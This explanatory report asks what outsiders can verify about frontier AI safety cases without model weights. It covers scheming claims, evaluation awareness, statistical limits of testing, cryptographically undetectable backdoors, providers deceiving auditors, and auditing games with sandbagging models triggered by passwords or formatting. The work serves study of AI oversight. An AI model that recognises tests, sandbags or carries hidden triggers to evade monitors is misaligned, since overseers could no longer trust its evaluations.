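# What outside researchers can verify about an AI safety case without the model's weights

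## Safety cases, their claims and the ways an outsider can check them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries have since adopted it. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

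The developer holds most of the evidence for a safety case, along with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers of closed models do not give out the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Outside researchers can still check a good deal, though how much depends on what the claim is about, how strong a conclusion they want to draw and what access the developer grants.

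### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts: a claim about the system in its setting, evidence (a test result, a document or a log), and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a cyberattack, and offer as evidence that the model failed all forty tasks in a hacking test. In its argument, the developer still has to show that the tasks are no harder than the steps of a real attack, and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best work. If either point is false, the test result could be accurate and still not support the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template because it offers evidence for a claim about novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two.

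*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, and holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems meet that bar. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could do this for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could do no serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would still work even if it tried to scheme. Evidence that the model is reasonably aligned with its developers could add support.

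No developer has a case of this kind that would satisfy a nuclear inspector. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", though the company wants structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for outputs that score well). Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that the AI literature mostly argues at the end that a finished model showed no dangerous behaviour in tests, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from the first design to decommissioning. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test flights succeeded. If they are right, a good safety case will contain many claims about training and day-to-day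 operation, which testing the finished model cannot settle.

### Four claims about subversion

Such claims make up most of the list in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October. Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming. It narrows that loose word to one question: do models ever try to subvert their own, or their successors', alignment and control mechanisms? To go on developing frontier AI safely, it holds, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

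1. The training claim: training gave the model no incentive to subvert.
2. The propensity claim: strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The deployment claim: the model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The detection claim: the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

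The short names are not Apollo's. To check any of the four, an outsider has to examine the more specific technical claims that support it, which fall into four kinds. Interpretability findings are about what a model's internal computation represents, for example that a certain pattern of activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input) appears when the model represents a situation as a test. Claims about training data cover what the model was trained on and what the developer kept out, and training data here includes the tasks and rewards of reinforcement learning. Claims about the robustness of evaluations are that a test result would hold under a harder or different test. The fourth kind is about monitors, which are systems, often other AI models, that read an AI's actions or reasoning and flag suspect ones. These claims cover how much misbehaviour a monitor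 catches and where it is running.

| Claim | Kinds of technical claim it rests on | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training data, including tasks and rewards | A training task in which disabling oversight raised the score |
| Propensity | Robustness of evaluations; interpretability, where the model may recognise a test | A repeatable test in which the model tries to disable oversight |
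| Deployment | Monitoring | One attempt in the internal logs |
| Detection | Monitoring; interpretability, where written reasoning may not match the computation | Subversive reasoning, planted by a tester, that the monitors miss |

A wide range of material is relevant to the training claim. In a July 2026 proposal for outside assessments of training runs, Apollo Research lists intermediate checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the task environments, the reward signals, the fine-tuning datasets and the developer's responses to warning signs. Very little of this leaves a trace that a user of the finished model could recognise.

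The propensity claim looks the easiest for an outsider to check, since anyone with access to the model can run tests. But the tests can mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will pass every test it notices. The table includes interpretability here because the model's activations might show that it recognized a test even when its output does not.

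The deployment claim depends on the detection claim, because an empty log is reassuring only if the monitors covered everywhere the model worked and would have caught an attempt. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, put coverage first among the claims they want developers to make about their monitors. The detection claim often depends in turn on legible reasoning, since monitors commonly read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Apollo Research insists that this reasoning stay legible. If a model could plan subversion without writing anything recognisable, a monitor that reads text would have nothing to flag.

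### Refuting, confirming and authenticating

Verification can mean refuting a claim with a counterexample, confirming it by giving good grounds that it is true, or authenticating a result by showing that it came from the stated model, code and data.

A developer might claim that its model never tries to switch off a monitor during coding work, and report 10,000 test runs without an attempt. An outsider with ordinary access might then give the model a coding task and see it delete the monitor's configuration file. If the outsider can repeat the result, they have refuted the claim that the model never does this, without needing the weights.

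If an outsider repeats the whole test and also finds no attempt in 10,000 runs, this partly confirms the original result. When an event fails to occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.03% here. A model with a rate just under that limit would still average almost 300 attempts per million runs. Applying this limit to real work also assumes that the test runs resemble that work and that the model behaves the same way in both, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

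An outsider may also worry that the 10,000 runs came from an earlier, less dangerous version of the model, or that the developer made 12,000 runs and dropped the unfavorable ones. Authentication would rule out both, through a tamper-proof record that ties every run to the current model and the published test code. It would not show whether the test was good enough for its results to count as evidence.

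At present, outsiders often have to do without authentication. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI assured the nonprofit evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance puts the company's reputation behind the claim but doesn't give the evaluator a way to check it.

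In a technical report of August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines the developer's own work through replication, a review of methods or a holistic review. In a replication, the assessor re-runs the developer's tests, ideally on a near-identical model and with the exact prompts and scoring rules. In a review of methods, the assessor asks whether a test measures what it should. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology but give little evidence of the ability to build a weapon. In a holistic review, which naturally suits a safety case, the assessor traces the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and looks for gaps, such as treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

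In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. The Frontier Model Forum also describes supplementation, in which outsiders provide the developer with expertise or staff, but this has less to do with checking claims.

In this scheme, "confirmatory" refers to what the assessor examines, whatever the outcome. A replication can refute a claim, and a robustness assessment that finds no problems can help confirm one. The distinction is still useful when considering access, because reviews of methods and reasoning rely mainly on documents. An assessor can find a fatal flaw in a safety case without prompting the model. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these reviews are limited, because documents describe the intended design and the system in operation may differ.

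### Why developers withhold the weights, and what they can offer instead

Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards through further training and share it with others, and the developer cannot recall it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of the model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after its purpose has ended.

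Several of these risks remain even if the weights never move. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They also note that a record of successful attacks on the safeguards would help an attacker who obtained it, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Developers therefore have reasons, some of them commercial, to restrict every kind of access.

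The usual terms for depth of access are black-box, grey-box and white-box, but authors disagree about what white-box means. Hurel and colleagues include full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues define it as the ability to read and change activations, use gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output) and fine-tune the model (train it further) towards any goal the evaluator chooses. The following sections use the second definition, under which an outsider can have white-box access to a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers. The five available arrangements are described below, roughly in order of how much they expose.

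The simplest form of access is black-box access through an API, an interface through which the outsider sends inputs and reads outputs. A public API may hide or summarise the model's chain of thought. An API for evaluators may show it in full, and may also offer earlier checkpoints, a "helpful-only" variant without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a way to turn off the filters around the model.

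Grey-box access adds limited internal signals, such as selected activations or the log-probabilities of tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. For example, if a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, a tester who can only draw samples needs about 100,000 of them to expect to see it once. A tester with log-probabilities can add them up across the answer's tokens to calculate its likelihood directly. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access.

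Under remote execution, the outsider writes code, the developer's machines run it, and only approved results come back. This allows white-box methods, including most interpretability work. But the outsider has to trust the developer to run the code unaltered on the right model, and has to accept output checking, which means that results are reviewed or limited before they are released.

A secure enclave removes the need for part of that trust. It is hardware-isolated computing with encrypted memory, so even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. The hardware also signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software the enclave is running. This helps the outsider authenticate what was run, but it does not by itself let them see deeper into the model.

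In an on-site review, an outsider works within the developer's premises or systems as an embedded assessor, who can read training records and internal logs and question the staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this form of review on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model, and that some of the worst could arise during internal use, long before release. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. A pilot at OpenAI, announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), examines four areas that match the four claims.

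These five are not cumulative. An embedded assessor may have every log but no permission to access activations, and a stranger with an API key can happen to find a counterexample that the assessor missed.

### Access levels and the European Code of Practice

Evaluators need information and time as well as deep access to the model. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026 about tests for dangerous capabilities, treat these as three separate dimensions. Information covers the training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's own evaluations and the safeguards. The dimensions interact, since an evaluator with one week can make little use of documents that take three weeks to read. They also do not substitute for one another. For example, a hidden backdoor may be nearly undetectable in black-box testing even if the tester has the whole dataset. Charnock and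 colleagues use the three dimensions to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes what the previous one grants.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, filters on or off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | White-box: adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the filters |
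| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, how the developer curated them, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
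| Suggested for | Minor updates, or models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that hang on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means in practice, and that it offers three standards by which something may count as appropriate. "Best practice" means the techniques that model providers accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. "The state of the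 art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. "More innovative" processes go beyond the state of the art. Meeting one of the first two standards does not guarantee compliance.

Some passages of the Code are more concrete. Appendix 3.4, as the authors read it, has companies give evaluation teams the model specification (a document on intended behaviour), the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate to the risk and method. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Appendix 3.3 calls for an assessment of how well the safeguards work, including under attack. For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 gives outsiders access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought.

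The authors matched access levels to standards by combining these passages with a survey of the access companies had publicly granted. Black-box access before release was already common, so they classed it as best practice, and they inferred from Measure 3.5 that access to less guarded versions belonged in the same category. Fine-tuning and log-probabilities had each been offered by at least one company, so they classed both as state of the art. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so they classed it as "more innovative".

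The authors relied only on public information, and they present all this as their own interpretation of a text that can be read in other ways. Basing a standard on current practice also means that the standard would fall if every developer shared less information. In addition, the authors' descriptions of the levels don't fully match what the levels contain. AL1 includes the design and performance figures of the safeguards, because Appendix 3.3 seems to require them. The authors' own scale ranks this information as substantial, yet they summarise AL1 as "minimal information". They credit AL2 with longer evaluation windows, but its minimum is the same 20 days as AL1's.

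The three access levels suit some of the four claims about subversion better than others. They suit the propensity claim well, since it rests on tests of a model. AL3 would also help with the detection claim, because it provides activations and direct access to the filters. But none of the levels includes the task environments and reward signals that the training claim depends on, or the logs of internal use that the deployment claim needs, so an outsider could have everything in AL3 and still be unable to check either claim.

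## What queries alone can prove, in theory

An outsider with only API access can refute the claim that a model never tries to disable oversight, because one repeatable attempt is enough. To confirm the claim by queries alone, the outsider would have to test every input the model could receive, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that someone who refutes a safety claim by finding a prompt that defeats a safeguard still doesn't know why the safeguard failed or which parts of the model were responsible.

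A developer can instead make the weaker claim that the model fails at less than some stated rate. Queries can support this claim, and researchers can use elementary statistics to calculate how strongly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of inputs and a tester draws *n* inputs independently. Each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run has become only 5% likely:

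(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the limit given earlier. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need three billion clean trials.

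All this assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out what happens when they don't. One of its examples is a self-driving car that is tested with hardly any snow but used somewhere snowy. To put numbers on such a case, suppose a trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in one real input in ten, and the model always fails when it meets the trigger. A tester who runs 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. If the tester sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, while the true rate in real use is 10%.

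A safe model and an unsafe one would have produced the same 10,000 answers, so no statistical analysis of those answers can tell the two apart. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the real-world risk has, in the worst case, an average error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Here ε and δ are the trigger's frequency in testing and in real use, *L* is the extra harm when it appears, and *m* is the number of trials. With the numbers above and *L* = 1, the minimum is about 2.3 percentage points, some 75 times the limit the tester would have reported. A model that can recognise tests can use that ability as such a trigger.

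White-box access helps an auditor estimate the risk. Srivastava considers an auditor with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internals to predict whether the trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But someone must first build the probe, and the samples must come from real use, which an outsider may not have access to.

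### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail score loses information about how often a model fails. If a model refuses a dangerous question 999 times in 1,000, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a pass, as they would for a question the model always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this frequency with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The paper studies how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

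Their method keeps the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

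For example, suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour once in a million samples, and the worst in 1,000 elicits it once in 10,000. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so its exponent has shrunk by a third. If the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the tester can predict that the worst query in 100,000 will elicit the behaviour about once in 60 samples, even though the behaviour probably never appeared in the test.

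Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using as few as 100 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights, under 100,000 different system prompts. The average error on these questions was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, but they warn that the answers may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

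These are good results for a developer deciding where to look for trouble, but a safety case would need more. The forecast is too low one time in three, so it can't serve as an upper limit. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it fails on the snow example just as the rule of three does. The paper checks the method over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion conversations means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

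The method needs only modest access. Most of the experiments used log-probabilities, but in a smaller one the authors estimated elicitation probabilities for 10,000 queries by sampling at least 100 answers to each. Anyone with API access and the money for at least a million answers could do the same.

Later methods are designed to need fewer queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It generates answers with an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones often, and reweights them by how likely the target model would be to give them, which requires the target's log-probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches among the model's activations, which requires white-box access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) comes closest to an ordinary outsider's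 position. It estimates how often ten open-weight and two frontier models consume extreme amounts of resources, again for a fixed reference distribution of prompts.

### Backdoors that no feasible set of queries finds

Instead of drawing inputs at random, a tester can follow hunches and choose each query based on earlier answers. This may work far better than the rule of three suggests if the trigger has a recognisable theme, but cryptography can be used to build triggers that defeat this approach completely.

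*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

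The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input anyone would write, the original classifier decides. If it is valid, the checker overrides the classifier with whatever answer the company wants.

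To find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature without the key. The signature scheme makes this infeasible, so carefully chosen queries do no better than random ones. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't produce a new one.

An auditor with the weights might notice the signature checker in this construction, because it is not hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can tell the stronger version from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and training data. The stronger version applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is fixed random numbers and only the layer above is trained. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains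 a secret direction, and adding a small vector in that direction to any input flips the answer. Proof that the company ran the right algorithm would not help unless it also covered how the random numbers were drawn.

Access to the weights of such a network would not help the auditor detect the backdoor, so the limits of queries are only part of the difficulty.

Each construction rests on an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard:

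| Construction | What the auditor may hold | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures, added to any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) |
| Random first layer with cosine units | Weights and training data | Finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices is hard |
| Random first layer with ReLU units, the type common in modern networks | Weights and training data | Finding a hidden clique, a fully connected group of points, in a random graph is hard |

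Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The algorithm exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, which several encryption standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that generic lattices lack the special properties the attack needs. The cosine construction assumes only that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so this result does not undermine it.

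A separate set of classical attacks followed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. CIRG describes them as slightly subexponential and aimed at structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note drafted by ChatGPT, sketches extensions to general lattices under further assumptions. Even if these assumptions hold, the running time grows faster than any polynomial, and the theorem rules out only polynomial-time auditors, though the backdoor's builder might need larger keys. A disputed draft from August 2026 could be more serious because it claims an efficient quantum algorithm for general lattices.

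None of this affects the signature version, which can use almost any signature scheme. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also have unpublished findings that prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. If those findings broke one scheme, the builder could switch to another. Only the failure of one-way functions in general would rule out the construction.

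### Invented explanations

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows why an outsider who can't test every input can't rely on a remote server's explanations instead. A lender's server could refuse an applicant for an unlawful reason and report a lawful one. The paper compares such a server to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes.

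Suppose a dishonest provider makes a decision about someone using both legitimate and discriminatory features. It then constructs a second classifier that uses only the legitimate features and gives the same answer for this person, and it explains that classifier instead. Such a classifier is easy to find because, when there are two possible decisions, exactly half of all classifiers that use only legitimate features give this person the same decision. The explanation is true of the user's own case, fits the decision and mentions nothing unlawful, so the user cannot detect the lie from it.

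With several queries, a user may be able to detect the deception. If two people match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions, the provider must be using some other feature. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that every discriminatory classifier has at least one such pair, so an exhaustive search would always find one. Any such pair proves the deception, but a partial search that finds none is only weak evidence that the provider is honest.

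To see how long a search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and swapped four sensitive features between real profiles. Swapping all four changed the decision 4.25% of the time, and swapping only the feature for sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to rule out discrimination with 99% confidence. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and about 107 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. Either way, a provider that limits each user's queries could stop the search early.

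The same argument also applies to a monitor. Suppose a developer says its monitor passed a transcript because the AI didn't touch any security settings. One transcript can't show whether the monitor follows that rule. An outsider would learn more by submitting pairs of transcripts that match on everything the rule mentions and checking whether the monitor gives them different verdicts.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

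A provider can also alter the answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and later switches to a more accurate one that may be unfair. The replacement must agree with the original on every input the auditor tried, because the auditor could send those inputs again, but it can differ on any other input. A language model that samples its answers would give the platform even more freedom, since a model that hasn't been replaced may also answer the same question differently the second time.

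A provider that can recognise the auditor's queries can deceive the auditor by changing some of its answers, without using a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines how few answers the provider would have to flip to hide a gap between two groups, and finds that the number grows with the size of the smaller group. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 queries, half about each group, and the approval rates differ by 15 percentage points where the auditor would tolerate five. Flipping 50 answers narrows the gap to five points, which is enough to pass. If only 50 of the queries are about the smaller group, five flips are enough.

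One defence is to mix in canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider flips *m* of *n* answers without knowing which are canaries, and the auditor detects every flipped canary, then *k* canaries catch the provider with probability 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 3*n*/*m* canaries for a 95% chance of catching it. That is about 60 canaries if the provider flips 50 of 1,000 answers, and about 600 if it flips five. This limits the method when flips are rare, because an auditor who already knows that many true answers has less need of an audit.

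*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) relies on less exact knowledge. The provider's best strategy is to flip as few answers as possible, and the auditor detects the manipulation when the answers look implausible given the auditor's private data. This works only if the provider doesn't know what the auditor expects, since it could otherwise fit its answers to those expectations. A provider that supplies the audit data can also choose a misleading sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies statistical tests for detecting such samples and describes the field as an arms race.

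These papers study classifiers and fairness, where an auditor counts yes-or-no answers. An evaluator of a frontier model faces a similar problem whenever the developer can identify its account. Its queries test whatever the developer chose to serve to that account, and linking the results to the model that the public uses is an authentication problem.

### If ordinary models are not the worst case

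The backdoor theorems show that there can be models with backdoors that no auditor can detect, but not that any developer has built such a model or that training would produce one by accident. There is no reason to expect gradient descent to assemble a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept because training adjusts the random starting weights of most networks, and they leave open whether the hidden direction would survive that.

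Kaneko (2026) proves part of this reply in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The theorem covers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples, by showing the model many inputs with and without the trigger and the desired response to each. For the attack to work, the training process has to learn the rule that separates the two kinds of input. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

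This result narrows the threat but offers little to an outsider with an API key. It assumes the defender has white-box access and already knows some triggers, but finding the first trigger is the hard part of black-box testing. The theorem covers reconstructing the backdoor's rule from known triggers, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness of training, and a developer can do both.

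If a developer is honest and its model contains nothing cryptographic, any dangerous trigger would be something that training could teach, such as a topic, a writing style or the signs of a test. A determined search has a real chance of finding such triggers, so a search that finds nothing is better evidence than it would be in the worst case. Experiments with planted flaws can help show how much better. The rule of three would still apply, because it doesn't assume dishonesty, and test inputs that differ from real ones would still be a problem.

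The assumption that a model is ordinary also needs support that queries can't supply, since a backdoored model would give the same answers. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. The assumptions they list include that the testers considered every relevant threat, that failure at a test task implies failure at the dangerous task, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. They think developers may be able to justify these where the worry is human misuse, because testers can try whatever a malicious person would try. They see no clear way at present to justify the third assumption for a model that might act on its own and deliberately underperform in tests.

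## Experiments with planted flaws: how much access auditors needed

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can measure how often auditors with a given kind of access find it. Nobody can measure this with an ordinary model, because a search that finds nothing may mean either that the model is sound or that the auditors missed something. The results are evidence in a dispute about whether outside auditors need more than an API.

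### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer instead of searching for them through queries. The paper notes that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones.

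Casper and colleagues also think that white-box access can support claims that a flaw is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples of it not pandering. An auditor who can see the model's activations can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, so it is unlikely to act on it. This is better evidence than a collection of examples, although the classifier might be too weak to detect the difference.

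Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least black-box access. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who examines only those can't be sure how the released model behaves. The model's answers are direct evidence of that. Black-box tests also expose fewer trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur compare them to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

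They go too far in saying that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the model recognises tests or if the provider serves the auditor a different model. But they concede that auditors can learn nothing from queries about a developer's intentions or practices, and they give a good example of what an auditor could miss. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the objective could have questioned it much earlier.

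The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both acknowledge that API access is sometimes not enough, and neither includes an experiment that measures how much each extra kind of access adds. Casper and colleagues also list which techniques each level of access allows. In their list, an auditor who can run anything on a model but can't copy it can still do everything else that full access allows.

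### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the reward system used to train it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and the fourth had only an API. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, three of the four teams detected the objective. The team with only the API failed.

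This result doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference, so it supports Casper and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the behaviour, so a team could find the objective by searching those documents without examining the model. Only one team was limited to the API, and its failure could also have been bad luck.

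There is some evidence that the model's internals were useful by themselves. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the same work as showing that sparse autoencoders can recover hidden objectives. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

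### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports games that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A red team of three or four people fine-tuned five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which ones. The blue team had the weights throughout, so the results don't compare weight access with API access, but they do show what the team gained from different uses of the weights.

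In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes on the activations to detect deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It never saw the red team's training data.

One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. To attract suspicion, the red team gave odd habits, such as double negatives and sudden changes of language, to two of the three models that were not sandbagging. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger.

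The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It suspected all three sound models and concluded that only Cedar, which was flawed, was fit to deploy. By the end of the second phase it had classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

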